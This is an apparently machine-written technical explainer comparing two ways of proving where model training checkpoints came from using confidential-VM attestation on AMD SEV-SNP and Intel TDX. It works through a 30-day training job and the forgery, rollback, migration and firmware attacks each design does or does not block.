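# Signing Training Checkpoints: One Attested Key or a Fresh Attestation Report Each Time

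## Checkpoints, attestation reports and the two ways to join them

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training software saves checkpoints at intervals during a run, usually with the optimizer's internal state so that the run can resume after a crash. Developers also evaluate checkpoints, fine-tune them and deploy one as the finished model. A large checkpoint can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so people refer to it by a checkpoint digest, a short hash of the saved state. Changing a single weight changes the digest. The digest identifies the weights exactly but contains no information about where they came from.

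A company that pays a contractor to train a model may want that information, because it cannot easily tell whether the contractor ran the whole job. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs for tracking models from data to deployment, considers training providers that skip steps to save money, model-hosting sites that serve one model with the signature of another, and developers who misreport what went into a model. Regulators have a related interest. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points to rules such as the EU's AI Act, which cover training procedures and the origin of data, and notes that a developer with a confidential dataset may struggle to prove compliance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an automated check that a training workload followed the rules, after which the machine would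 sign a certificate without disclosing the model's details.

In all these cases the developer or its contractor is the party in doubt, so a signature made with the developer's own key does little to resolve that doubt. The evidence has to rest on a party that the developer does not control, which here is the processor's manufacturer.

### What a confidential VM protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to read or change. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs as a TEE; AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on the host, can read and change an ordinary VM's memory. Under SEV-SNP, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor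 never holds, and hardware checks detect any attempt to replace, replay or remap that memory. The hypervisor can still pause the VM, deny it resources or shut it down. Attackers can still exploit bugs in the VM's own software and some side channels (leaks through timing or shared caches). The threat model also excludes invasive physical attacks on the running machine.

Cloud customers normally use a confidential VM to keep the cloud operator out. With checkpoints, the VM's own tenant may be the one cheating. The verifier, the party that checks the evidence and decides whether to accept a checkpoint, therefore has to know exactly what software the VM is running. Who houses the machine also matters, because a developer that trains on its own servers has both a motive to cheat and physical access, which the threat model assumes nobody abuses.

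Training also needs GPUs, which by default sit outside the VM's protection. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which all traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and among GPUs, is encrypted (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The GPU produces a report on its firmware and configuration, which the verifier needs alongside the VM's report. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports in one request, for up to eight GPUs. Intel stresses that a GPU is not a complete TEE by itself, because trust in it depends on the confidential VM that controls it. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for clusters of confidential VMs, likewise puts the GPU's evidence into the machine's combined report. However, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that some metadata for the command queues between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU stays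 unencrypted, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands, although it could not read their contents.

### What an attestation report contains

An attestation report is a hardware-signed statement of what the TEE loaded and on what platform. On SEV-SNP, software inside the VM requests the report from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU die, whose firmware assembles and signs it. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) allows a VM to request any number of reports at any time. The hypervisor carries the messages between the VM and the firmware. It can refuse to deliver them, but it cannot read or alter them because the VM and the firmware encrypt them with keys that only those two hold.

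The report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the launch measurement, the VM's security policy, an identifier for the chip, and the TCB version, which is the set of version numbers of the firmware and microcode that the TEE's security depends on. Some fields, including the TCB version, can change between reports from the same VM. The policy is worth checking separately because one of its bits permits debugging, and a host that can debug a VM can decrypt its memory.

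The launch measurement is a hash of what the VM contained when it started. The firmware builds it up page by page as the hypervisor loads the initial memory. For each page, it hashes together the running value, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the result. Asad and colleagues list what the measurement covers in a typical setup where the hypervisor passes the kernel in directly: the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that the kernel unpacks at boot), the kernel's command line and the initial CPU state.

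The measurement does not cover anything the VM loads after boot, including file systems on disk and code from the network, or any later change in memory. This is a serious gap for a training job, because the training script, dataset and starting weights are usually loaded after boot. A builder can narrow the gap by putting the training code in the initial ramdisk, or by putting the hash of a read-only disk image on the kernel command line so that the measured kernel rejects any other image. The data needs to be hashed during the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each training record, together with its position in the dataset, as the software reads it from untrusted storage, so a host that swaps or reorders records changes the final hash value.

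A correct launch measurement shows which software started, but not whether that software is trustworthy, since an image with a backdoor also has a valid measurement. Somebody therefore has to inspect the source, build the image from it and compute the expected hash. The build must be identical byte for byte, because even a stray timestamp or an unpinned dependency can change the hash. If verification happens years later, the developer must have kept the sources and build tools along with the checkpoints.

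Attestation is useful for checkpoints because of the report data field, which holds 64 bytes that software in the VM can set to any value. The firmware signs these bytes with the rest of the report without interpreting them. AMD notes that a valid signature proves that the data came from the VM the report describes, and gives binding a public key to a particular VM as an example use. The host can also request reports about a VM, but the firmware fills the report data in those with zeros, so a dishonest operator cannot use them to insert the digest of a checkpoint that the VM never produced.

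The report data field holds 64 bytes, enough for one SHA-512 digest or for a SHA-256 digest and 32 bytes of other data. To record more, the software writes a longer document, puts its hash in the report data and supplies the document separately. For a checkpoint, the document might list the job, the training step, the checkpoint digest and the previous checkpoint's digest. The 64 bytes carry no label, so a verifier can tell a hash of a public key from a hash of a checkpoint only by knowing what the measured software puts there.

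A chain of certificates links the signature on the report to the manufacturer. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key, which signs the reports. The chip derives its attestation key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the TCB version, so a firmware update results in a new attestation key and a new certificate. A verifier downloads the certificates from AMD but should already hold its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.

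Intel TDX reaches the same result with an extra step. As Cheng, Ozga and colleagues describe in *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the CPU first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel-signed TEE on the host, checks that report and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. The two systems also measure software differently, but are otherwise fairly similar.

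| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the report | Firmware on the AMD Secure Processor | Quoting Enclave on the host |
| Launch measurement | One hash, covering the virtual firmware and, in the setup above, the kernel, ramdisk and command line | A hash called MRTD, covering the virtual firmware |
| Software that starts later | No hardware register | Four runtime registers; the kernel, ramdisk and boot parameters go into one of them |
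| Report data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Certificate chain | AMD root, intermediate key, chip's attestation key | Intel, platform's certification key, Quoting Enclave's attestation key |

A runtime register holds a hash that software can extend after launch but cannot reset. Anyone verifying a TDX quote has to check the runtime registers as well as MRTD, because MRTD alone does not identify the operating system. The training software can also use these registers to record the code it loads after boot.

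### One attested key, or a report per checkpoint

With one attested key, the software in the VM creates a signing key pair when it starts, puts the hash of the public key in the report data and requests a single report. From then on it signs every checkpoint digest with the private key and has no further need of the AMD Secure Processor. Spoczynski and colleagues follow this pattern when they sign the records of each training step with a key that the TEE generates, and the company EQTY, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, uses a session key in a similar role. The chain, with each item vouching for the next, runs as follows:

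> AMD root key → AMD intermediate key → chip's attestation key → one report (launch measurement + hash of the public signing key) → signing key → signature on each checkpoint digest → checkpoint

With a report per checkpoint there is no signing key. The software hashes each checkpoint as it saves it, puts the digest in the report data and requests a new report, which then serves as the signature. Chantasantitam and colleagues work this way on TDX: each operation, such as a training run or a fine-tuning run, ends in its own quote, whose report data binds the hashes of the inputs and of the resulting model. The chain is two links shorter, because the signing key and its signature both drop out:

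> AMD root key → AMD intermediate key → chip's attestation key → a new report for each checkpoint (launch measurement + checkpoint digest) → checkpoint

If the VM signs every checkpoint with one attested key, anyone who copies the private key out of the VM can sign any file as though the training run had produced it, and the single attestation report will support every such signature. Using a fresh report for each checkpoint leaves no such key to steal, but the VM has to request a new report from the hardware every time.

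### A 30-day job with 720 checkpoints

We compare the designs using one example. A developer trains a model for 30 days in a single confidential VM with its GPUs attached, and the same VM does the signing. It saves a checkpoint every hour, 720 in all. Late on day 12, just after checkpoint 288, the VM goes down. The developer relaunches it from the same image, and training resumes for the remaining 432 checkpoints. Two years after the job ends, a verifier receives the final checkpoint, possibly with some earlier ones, and has to decide whether this run produced them.

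With a report per checkpoint, the developer ends up with 720 reports. One attested key produces 720 signatures and two reports, because the private key was lost with the VM's memory in the crash on day 12 and the restarted VM had to create another. A single key lasts the whole run only if the VM never restarts or the software seals a copy of the key to disk. AMD's firmware gives each VM instance a report ID that lasts as long as the instance does, so reports from before and after the crash carry different IDs, which reveals the restart.

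The restart also creates a vulnerability that neither design fixes by itself. The new VM reads checkpoint 288 from storage after it boots, so the launch measurement does not cover that file. If the developer swapped in weights from another run, all 432 later checkpoints would still have valid evidence. To prevent this, the measured software has to verify the evidence for checkpoint 288 before loading it, and the evidence for checkpoint 289 has to include the digest of checkpoint 288. Spoczynski and colleagues similarly link their records by embedding the hash of each input's record in the output's record.

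The VM no longer exists by the time the verifier looks, so the verifier cannot show that a report is fresh in the usual way, by sending the VM an unpredictable value (a nonce) and looking for it in the report data. AMD will have replaced the firmware of two years ago, and researchers may have found a way to extract attestation keys from that generation of chips. The verifier has the checkpoint, the reports and any signatures, the GPU evidence, and whatever certificates and build files the developer kept.

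## Signing every checkpoint with one attested key

Some systems outside model training also attest one signing key and then use it many times. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents whose software creates a signing key inside an Intel TDX VM at startup and binds the public key into one hardware attestation. The software then signs the record of each agent run with that key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running language models on several parties' private data, also reuses one attested key, because a hardware attestation for every party, record and model call would make up most of its overhead.

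### Creating the key and attesting to it

For a training job, the measured software in the VM goes through these steps:

1. Generate a key pair in protected memory, from random numbers that the host cannot predict.
2. Put a 32-byte hash of the public key and a 32-byte run identifier in the report data.
3. Request the attestation report, along with the GPUs' evidence.
4. Publish the report, the public key and the certificates before the first checkpoint exists.
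5. At each checkpoint, hash the weights in protected memory, build a message around the digest, sign it, and write the checkpoint and the signed message to storage.

A host that could predict the random numbers could compute the private key. *MammothDP* (2026) trains decision trees in a TEE on data from several owners. It combines random values from all the owners to make its random seed, so the seed is unpredictable as long as one owner is honest.

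The run identifier ties the key to one job. A good choice is the hash of a short document that names the job, lists the hashes of the training configuration, the dataset and the starting weights, and includes a nonce from the customer. The nonce shows that the VM obtained the report after the customer chose the nonce. A verifier two years later has to rely on the customer's record of that nonce.

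The software and the verifier also need to agree in advance on how to encode the public key for hashing, because the same key can be written in several formats, and each format gives a different hash.

Publishing the report early limits what a dishonest developer can choose later. Otherwise, the developer could launch ten VMs from the same image, each with its own key and genuine report, and decide at the end which one to present as the job. If the customer received one report on day 1, the developer can't present any of the other nine VMs instead. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protocol for running safety benchmarks in a TEE, also publishes its attestation before anyone uses the key, though that key is for encryption. The model's developer checks the attestation and then encrypts the model to the key.

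In our 30-day job, the developer relaunches the VM on day 12. The second report, from the relaunched VM, should carry the same run identifier as the first, and the customer needs both reports.

### What each signed message contains

Write R for the run identifier, sᵢ for the training step at the i-th checkpoint, dᵢ for the checkpoint digest and H for a hash function. The i-th message and its signed form are then:

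> Mᵢ = (label, R, sᵢ, dᵢ, H(Sᵢ₋₁))
>
> Sᵢ = (Mᵢ, signature on Mᵢ)

S₀ is the attestation report, so the first message refers to the evidence for the key that signs it. Each part of the message blocks a different kind of cheating.

Without a digest of the checkpoint in the signed message, the signature isn't tied to any weights. Developers are more likely to include a digest that covers too little than to omit it. If the digest covers the weights but not the optimizer state, a developer can resume from the right weights with an altered optimizer state and steer the later training. In *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, Liu and Sharma (2026) count swapping the optimizer state as one of only three ways to get an invalid update past their checks, so they record that state separately. If each message contains one hash for the weights and another for the rest of the checkpoint,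 a verifier who receives only the finished model can still check its weights.

The **step number** in each signed message lets a verifier who has only the last message see how much training the software recorded. Without it, a contractor who stops training at checkpoint 600 could hand over that checkpoint as number 720. A verifier with all the signed messages could count them instead.

**Run identifier.** If the VM trains one model and then shuts down, the identifier in the message only repeats the one in the report. It matters when one VM trains several models under the same key, as in a search over training settings. Without it, the developer could pass off a checkpoint from one variant as the checkpoint the customer ordered.

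Including the hash of the previous signed message links the messages into a chain. Duddu and colleagues chain their records in a similar way. Each link hashes the previous link's value, a sequence number and the new record's own hash, so removing, reordering or changing any record changes the final value. But a chain is not evidence of origin, because anyone can compute a consistent one for a forged history. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which chains the checkpoint hashes before and after every training step, likewise notes that an intact chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. The signatures have to provide that evidence.

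The chain also connects the two halves of the run across the crash on day 12, because message 289 carries the hash of message 288 as signed by the old VM with the old key. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a system that signs evidence every 30 seconds about how someone wrote a document and handles interruptions similarly. Its first checkpoint after a restart contains a recovery marker and links by hash to the last checkpoint before the restart, and the verifier lowers its rating of the evidence in proportion to the length of the gap.

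The chain of signed messages doesn't stop the developer from restarting the VM from checkpoint 400, retraining with different data, and repeating this until one branch looks best, because every branch has a valid chain. *MammothDP* prevents this kind of rollback by refusing to continue unless the hash in its saved state matches a copy that it stores separately. In a training job, the customer could hold that copy if the developer sends each signed message as soon as the VM produces it. A second branch would then show up as two different messages with the same predecessor.

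The other attack is to drop messages from the end, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. In the scheme of Duddu and colleagues, a consistent record without a valid hardware attestation counts only as the beginning of an unfinished run. A checkpoint signer can similarly label the last message to mark the run as complete.

The label also identifies the type of message. A key that signs checkpoints may also sign dataset records or test results, and without a label, a signature on one could pass for a signature on another. Builders can use an existing format such as the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, which comes from the software supply-chain project in-toto and signs a document's type together with its contents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals records of AI agent sessions, uses this format.

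### What the verifier has to assume

A verifier who accepts a checkpoint on this evidence relies on four premises:

1. The report is genuine, meaning that AMD hardware signed it for a VM with the stated launch measurement.
2. The measured code created the signing key inside the VM and never exports the private half.
3. The measured code signs only checkpoints that its own training run produced.
4. Nobody compromised the VM between the report and the signature.

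If all four hold, a valid signature under the attested key means this run produced the checkpoint. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

The certificate chain is evidence that the report is genuine, and the verifier can check it mechanically, along with the TCB version and the VM's security policy. This evidence is strong as long as attestation keys stay inside the chips. But Asad and colleagues cite researchers who chained firmware vulnerabilities to extract the root attestation seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which allowed them to forge reports.

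To check that the code creates the private key and keeps it, the verifier relies on the launch measurement and a review of the source code behind it. A reviewer looks for any way the key could get out, such as a log file, a crash dump, a backup or a remote login. Even a well-meant optimization can create one. *Sentry* (2025) hashes and signs checkpoints on the GPU because moving large models to the CPU is slow, so it copies the private key into GPU memory. A verifier of such a system needs the GPU's evidence to support claims about the key as well as the training.

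The review also has to cover what happens after boot. Duddu and colleagues concede that their TDX quote covers the kernel and initial ramdisk but cannot by itself show that the software later installed its sandbox rules. They suggest recording the rules in a runtime register. SEV-SNP has no such register, so the rules for SEV-SNP belong in the measured image.

The signing key can also leave the machine through migration, because a migrated VM takes its memory with it. A code review would miss this. Asad and colleagues list VM migration among the hypervisor's powers, with the Secure Processor carrying out the move. The verifier should require a launch policy that forbids migration.

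Source review also has to support the claim that the code signs only its own checkpoints. The reviewer traces how the digest reaches the signing function. If that function accepts a digest from any process, it will sign anything. If the software writes the checkpoint to disk and then reads it back to hash it, the host can swap the file in between. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* prevents such a swap for its inputs by hashing the copy in protected memory. A checkpoint signer should likewise hash the checkpoint in protected memory before writing it out.

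A full review is hardly realistic when the image contains a Linux kernel, GPU drivers and a machine-learning framework. Builders can put the signing code in a small separate program, as Duddu and colleagues do with the monitor that writes their records, which the agent cannot tamper with. This protects the key better than the messages, because a compromised training process may be unable to read the key but still able to send the wrong weights to a signer that is working correctly.

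### The premise that weakens every hour

The evidence does not directly support the claim that nobody compromised the VM after the attestation report, because a VM that an attacker took over on day 3 would still have the same launch measurement on day 12.

The attacker may well be the developer, who supplies the training data and configuration files. Asad and colleagues point out that if the VM's kernel has a flaw, anyone who can deliver malicious input through legitimate channels can exploit it. A training job continually reads input through such channels, so one malformed data file that triggers a bug in the data loader could expose the signing key.

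Let h be the chance that someone compromises the VM in any given hour, and suppose for simplicity that it stays constant. The chance that the VM is still sound t hours after the report is then:

> (1 − h)ᵗ

If h is one in ten thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance is 99.99% at the first checkpoint and 97.2% at checkpoint 288, just before the crash. The relaunched VM has a new key, so the chance returns to nearly 100%, then falls to 95.8% by checkpoint 720, 432 hours later. Nobody knows the real value of h, and it would jump on the day someone published a bug in the image's kernel. But each additional hour with the same key multiplies the chance by a number no greater than one, so the chance can't rise.

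The problem is worse if the verifier cannot tell when the VM made a signature. Someone who steals the first key in hour 288 can sign a false message for checkpoint 1 and a false chain that follows from it. The verifier must therefore apply the 97.2% figure to every signature under that key, including those from the first morning, and the figure keeps falling for as long as a copy of the key exists. Early messages that the customer received at the time would contradict the forged chain.

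### Why a valid report and a valid signature are not enough

A verifier can find both the attestation report and the checkpoint's signature valid even if the private key was never inside the TEE. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) calls this key substitution. It is a draft submitted by individuals to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. It concerns the keys behind website certificates and encrypted connections, but the argument also applies to checkpoints.

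In the simple version of the attack, the attacker has a good key inside a TEE and a bad key outside it, with a genuine report for the good key. The attacker signs with the bad key and attaches the good key's report. The signature and the report each pass when checked separately. To catch this, the verifier has to hash the public key that verified the signature and compare the result with the report data.

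That comparison does not stop a subtler attack. The draft discusses systems that hash a description of a key and pass the hash to the hardware as a challenge, which is essentially how report data works on SEV-SNP and TDX. A process inside the TEE could forward a description that it received from outside, and the hardware would sign it. In the 30-day job it could go like this:

1. The developer generates a key pair on a laptop.
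2. The developer logs in to the training VM, because the image happens to allow remote login.
3. From inside the VM, the developer requests a report with the hash of the laptop's public key in the report data.
4. AMD's firmware signs the report without interpreting those bytes.

The report is genuine, the launch measurement is correct, the hash matches and every signature verifies. Asking the signer to sign a fresh challenge would not help, because the laptop could do that too. A signature shows that the signer controls the private key, but not where the key is.

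Reddy and colleagues propose that the hardware-backed attestation key should directly sign a statement containing the public key and its properties, such as whether software can extract the private key. The attested environment must have generated the key itself. SEV-SNP and TDX reports have no field for such a statement about a key in the VM's memory, so their verifiers must rely on report data and a review of the code. The image must allow only the signing program to request reports, and it must have no remote login and no way to run unmeasured scripts.

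Even with hardware support, the proposal would still require trust in the measured software. The draft makes trust in the key's stated properties depend on checking the measurements of the environment that generated the key. It also disclaims any guarantee that the key stays protected after attestation, that nobody exports it later, or that the platform remains in the same state, and the risk of these failures accumulates over a 30-day run.

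### How published systems do it

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski and colleagues use the TEE-generated key to sign records of whole pipeline operations, such as a fine-tuning run. When an operation ends, the software collects information about the system, adds the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. In the prototype, a helper program in a separate container watches the training pipeline and writes these records in the C2PA format. For each attestation request, it also produces a token that lists the public key, a validity period and the hardware measurements.

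The hardware's signature must cover the key, as Reddy and colleagues explain, so listing the key beside the measurements is not enough. A verifier would also want to know that the measurements cover the helper program, since that program signs the checkpoints.

Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of under 8% in all their tests, which they call preliminary, and attribute most of it to generating the records. In their two case studies, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results, so the figure is weak evidence about a month-long run on a much larger model. They also name GPU attestation as a gap in the hardware support available to them.

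The session-key schemes in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mainly cover the inputs to training. In an approach from the company EQTY Lab, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at startup, and a session key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with complete logs can then check that the software ran as claimed. This helps with files that the launch measurement leaves out, provided that the measured software records every one of them. Checkpoint signatures complement this by covering the outputs of training, and one key could sign both kinds of record.

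The session key could also sign the certificate that the same report proposes for workloads that pass an automated check. The check might use a restricted programming interface that blocks forbidden workloads, scan the code and usage data, or test specific claims by the developer. According to the report, a TEE makes records harder to falsify, but a developer can still train another model with ordinary software and no records. Sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access could probably defeat the TEE.

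If the signing key is kept outside a TEE, the verifier has to trust whoever manages it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a training platform that produces a signed inventory for each model, signs everything with one key pair that the platform manages. That is reasonable if customers trust the platform and doubt only the people who submit jobs, but it doesn't protect a customer who doubts the platform's operator.

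Liu and Sharma keep the key on the trainer's machine, inside obfuscated software that they assume the trainer cannot extract or imitate. This seems to protect the key less well than a TEE would, because the trainer controls the machine's memory and storage. To compensate, they rerun randomly chosen training steps and compare the results with the record. In their largest reference run, which trained a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the whole system in place.

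Rerunning steps would also help a verifier who relies on one attested key, because it tests the training without depending on the key. Given the code, the data and two neighbouring checkpoints from the 30-day job, with their optimizer states, the verifier could repeat the hour of training between them using about 1/720 of the run's compute. This works only if the training is exactly reproducible, and it would miss tampering in the hours the verifier did not repeat.

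## Requesting a new report for every checkpoint

Requesting a report for every checkpoint produces 720 attestation reports over the 30-day job. Much of each report repeats what the firmware recorded when the VM started, so a verifier has to know which fields are new to judge what the extra reports add.

### The procedure

At each checkpoint, the measured software goes through these steps:

1. Hash the checkpoint in protected memory.
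2. Build a short document containing the digest, the training step, the run identifier, a hash of the previous checkpoint's evidence and, if the customer has sent one, a nonce.
3. Hash the document with SHA-512, put the result in the report data and request a report.
4. Check the signature on the report, and check that the report data matches.
5. Store the document, the report and the attestation key's certificate beside the checkpoint.

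In the notation that we used for signed messages, with Nᵢ for the nonce and Eᵢ for the evidence on the i-th checkpoint:

> Dᵢ = (label, R, sᵢ, dᵢ, Nᵢ, H(Eᵢ₋₁))
>
> report data = SHA-512(Dᵢ)
>
> Eᵢ = (Dᵢ, the report)

At startup, the software requests a report, E₀, along with the GPUs' evidence. The verifier hashes the checkpoint and compares the result with dᵢ, hashes the document and compares that hash with the report data, then checks the report's certificates and fields.

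*The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists SNP_GET_REPORT as the call for requesting a report. Each request passes through the host, so a hostile host has more chances to interfere than it has with an attested key. AMD's specification lets the host turn on a setting that makes the firmware fill the report's signature field with zeros. If the software doesn't check each report when it arrives, a developer could train for a month and find out two years later that the evidence is worthless.

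If the host drops even one reply, the VM may be unable to get any more reports. The VM and the firmware number their messages, and the firmware rejects requests once the numbers no longer match. The builder has to decide in advance whether training should then stop or continue without evidence. With an attested key, this problem can arise only at startup.

### What a later report refreshes

The table below groups the fields by when the firmware sets them. It follows AMD's specification for version 3 of the report and adds two version 5 fields that Asad and colleagues describe.

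| Field | When the firmware sets it |
|---|---|
| Report data, privilege level of the requester, signature | At each request |
| Current TCB version, with the firmware's version and build numbers | Read again for each report |
| Committed TCB version (the host can't roll the firmware back below it) | Read again for each report |
| Reported TCB version (it determines which attestation key signs) | Read again for each report |
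| Current mitigation vector (version 5) | Read again for each report |
| Platform settings, such as whether the cores run two threads each | Read again, but some can't change while a VM is running |
| Launch measurement, security policy, host data | At launch |
| Launch TCB version, launch mitigation vector (version 5) | At launch |
| Identifiers and key digests that the VM's owner supplied | At launch |
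| Report ID | At launch |
| Chip identifier and CPU model | Same in every report unless the VM migrates or the host hides the identifier |

The mitigation vectors are sets of bits that record which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active, one vector at launch and one at the time of the report. They are useful because new firmware doesn't always activate a fix by itself. In a Linux kernel patch that Andersen reviewed for AMD, the host has to ask the firmware to start the mitigation for a given vulnerability. A verifier also needs AMD's security bulletins, which give the meaning of each bit.

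The reports for checkpoint 289 (the first after the crash) and checkpoint 720 contain the same 48-byte launch measurement, even if an attacker replaced the whole training program between them.

If a verifier already has one report from a VM, the only new information in a second report is that some code in that VM submitted a particular 64-byte value and that the machine had particular firmware and mitigations at the time. The second report is not evidence that the software from launch is still in control. The chance (1 − h)ᵗ that the VM is still sound after t hours falls at the same rate in both designs.

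### A firmware update at hour 300

The VM that relaunched after the crash has been running for 12 hours on firmware with TCB version A. Suppose the host updates the firmware to version B just after checkpoint 300.

AMD allows a host to replace the firmware while VMs are running. The update can be provisional at first, which lets the host go back to A if B causes trouble. Committing the update makes it permanent. If the host commits between checkpoints 301 and 302, the reports look like this:

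| | Checkpoint 300 | Checkpoint 301 | Checkpoint 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current TCB version | A | B | B |
| Committed TCB version | A | A | B |
| Reported TCB version | A | A | B |
| Launch TCB version | A | A | A |
| Launch measurement | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Report ID | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

With one attested key, the verifier would have a single report from this VM, made at startup, with A in every TCB field. If AMD had announced a flaw in A at hour 299, the verifier would have to assume that the machine ran the flawed firmware for the rest of the job. The clearest advantage of the hourly reports is that they narrow the exposure to the first 12 or 13 hours.

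The update can't repair an already compromised VM. If a host used the flaw at hour 295 to alter the training software, all 420 later reports would still show firmware B and the correct measurement. The verifier should check the launch TCB version as well as the current one, because the launch version is included to warn of this risk.

Each report also describes only the moment it was generated. While the update is provisional, the host could load B just before each checkpoint and return to A afterwards, and every report would show B as the current version. Only checking the committed version rules this out.

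The host can also keep the reported version at A after committing B, to give VM owners time to fetch the new certificates. Until it raises the reported version, the attestation key for version A signs the reports. Anyone who could extract that key through the flaw in A could forge a report with B in the current field. A strict verifier therefore judges each report by its reported version.

The update can also make report requests fail temporarily. Some cloud providers use an attestation key that AMD derives for the provider, so that reports don't reveal which chip signed them. Asad and colleagues describe this key as otherwise equivalent to the chip's own key for a verifier. The firmware deletes the loaded secret for the provider's key whenever the reported version changes, and the host has to load a new one. If the host has also barred the VM from using the chip's own key, report requests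 fail until the new secret is loaded. When a request fails this way, the software should keep the checkpoint's document and try again.

### Showing that the reports came from the same VM

The launch measurement can't show that 720 reports came from one VM, because every VM launched from the same image has the same measurement. A developer could run ten VMs and assemble the best-looking checkpoints from all of them.

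The report ID prevents this, because the firmware generates a new random 256-bit value for each VM at launch. AMD's specification explicitly assigns the ID to the VM instance, although Asad and colleagues label it a "per report identifier" in their diagram, which would make it useless for linking reports. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) also use the ID in their model to bind a report to one VM instance.

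In our example, the verifier should find exactly two report IDs, one on the 288 reports from before the crash and another on the 432 from after it. A third ID would mean that another VM produced some of the checkpoints, or that the VM moved to another machine, since importing a VM gives it a new ID.

Migration needs particular care in this design. Paradžik and colleagues used an automated prover to check whether a hostile host could misuse the firmware's commands. They proved 37 of 42 security properties, and the five failures all depend on migration. The messages between a VM and the firmware aren't tied to a particular machine, so after a VM requests a report, the host can move the VM to a second machine and have the firmware there answer. The report's chip identifier and committed TCB version then describe a machine where the VM wasn't running when it made the request.

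Paradžik and colleagues also describe a simpler attack, back-and-forth migration. The host runs the VM on a machine with vulnerable firmware and moves it to an up-to-date machine only when it needs a report. A month-long job with hourly reports would produce 720 reports listing up-to-date firmware, even though the training ran on vulnerable firmware. Since each import creates a new report ID, a verifier who compares the IDs should notice. Paradžik's team didn't try these attacks on real hardware, partly because open-source tools did not yet fully support SEV-SNP migration. They also left firmware updates out of their model, so their proofs don't cover the case at hour 300.

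The simplest defence is a launch policy that forbids a migration agent, the separate VM that manages migration. Under AMD's specification, a VM without an agent can still export itself, so the code review has to confirm that the measured software never does.

Each document also contains a hash of the previous evidence, which links the reports just as it links the signed messages under an attested key. These hashes show the order of the 432 reports from the second VM, which all carry the same report ID, and they connect the two halves of the run across the crash. A verifier should check both the hashes and the report ID, because a compromised VM can write a false chain of hashes, but nothing inside the VM can change the report ID.

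### Runtime registers

On SEV-SNP, everything a report contains about software after launch has to go through the report data. On Intel TDX, two quotes from the same VM can also differ in their runtime registers. Software extends a register with a value v by replacing the old contents with a hash of the old contents and v together:

> new register = SHA-384(old register, v)

Nobody can undo a register extension or choose the resulting value. For a training job, the measured software could extend a register with the hash of each script, configuration file and dataset shard before using it. It would also log the same hashes, and the verifier would replay the log to check that it produces the register value in the quote. If someone loaded an extra script on day 5, every quote from then on would reflect it, and deleting the log entry would make the replay fail.

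Extending a register with each checkpoint digest also blocks one form of rollback. If the developer returned to checkpoint 400 inside the same VM and retrained with other data, the digests from the abandoned branch would stay in the register. Restarting the VM would clear the register, so the chain between checkpoints is still needed.

A TDX quote has no equivalent of the report ID, but a register can serve the same purpose if the software extends it with a random number at startup. Every later quote from that VM then depends on the number.

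These registers record only what the software writes to them. An attacker who exploits a bug in the data loader to run code directly in memory leaves them unchanged. They work best when the measured software extends a register before it loads anything, so that a malicious file is recorded before it can take control.

A virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in ordinary PCs, offers similar registers on SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues describe running one in a small trusted module, in a part of the VM that the VM's own kernel can't read. The virtual TPM signs its register values with its own key, which a hardware report has to attest. This design still relies on a long-lived attested key, though the key is held in a much smaller program than the training software. To avoid relying on such a key, the module can put a hash of the register values in the report data of a new hardware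 report for each checkpoint.

### Any code in the VM can have a digest attested

A report over a checkpoint digest shows only that some code in the VM requested it. As in the laptop attack on an attested key, any process that can open the report interface can get a report over any value, including the digest of a model that the developer trained on another machine.

Having no signing key therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker who controls the VM can use the interface to request reports without one. Since reports contain no clock time, an attacker who takes over on day 20 could request a report over a document presented as describing checkpoint 295 from day 13. The report ID, launch measurement and signature would all be correct.

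This is still better than a stolen signing key because the attacker's power ends when the VM shuts down, whereas a copied key works for as long as the verifier accepts it. The refreshed fields can also expose the forgery. Every new report after the update at hour 300 shows B as the committed version, so a report forged then for checkpoint 295 would show B when it should show A.

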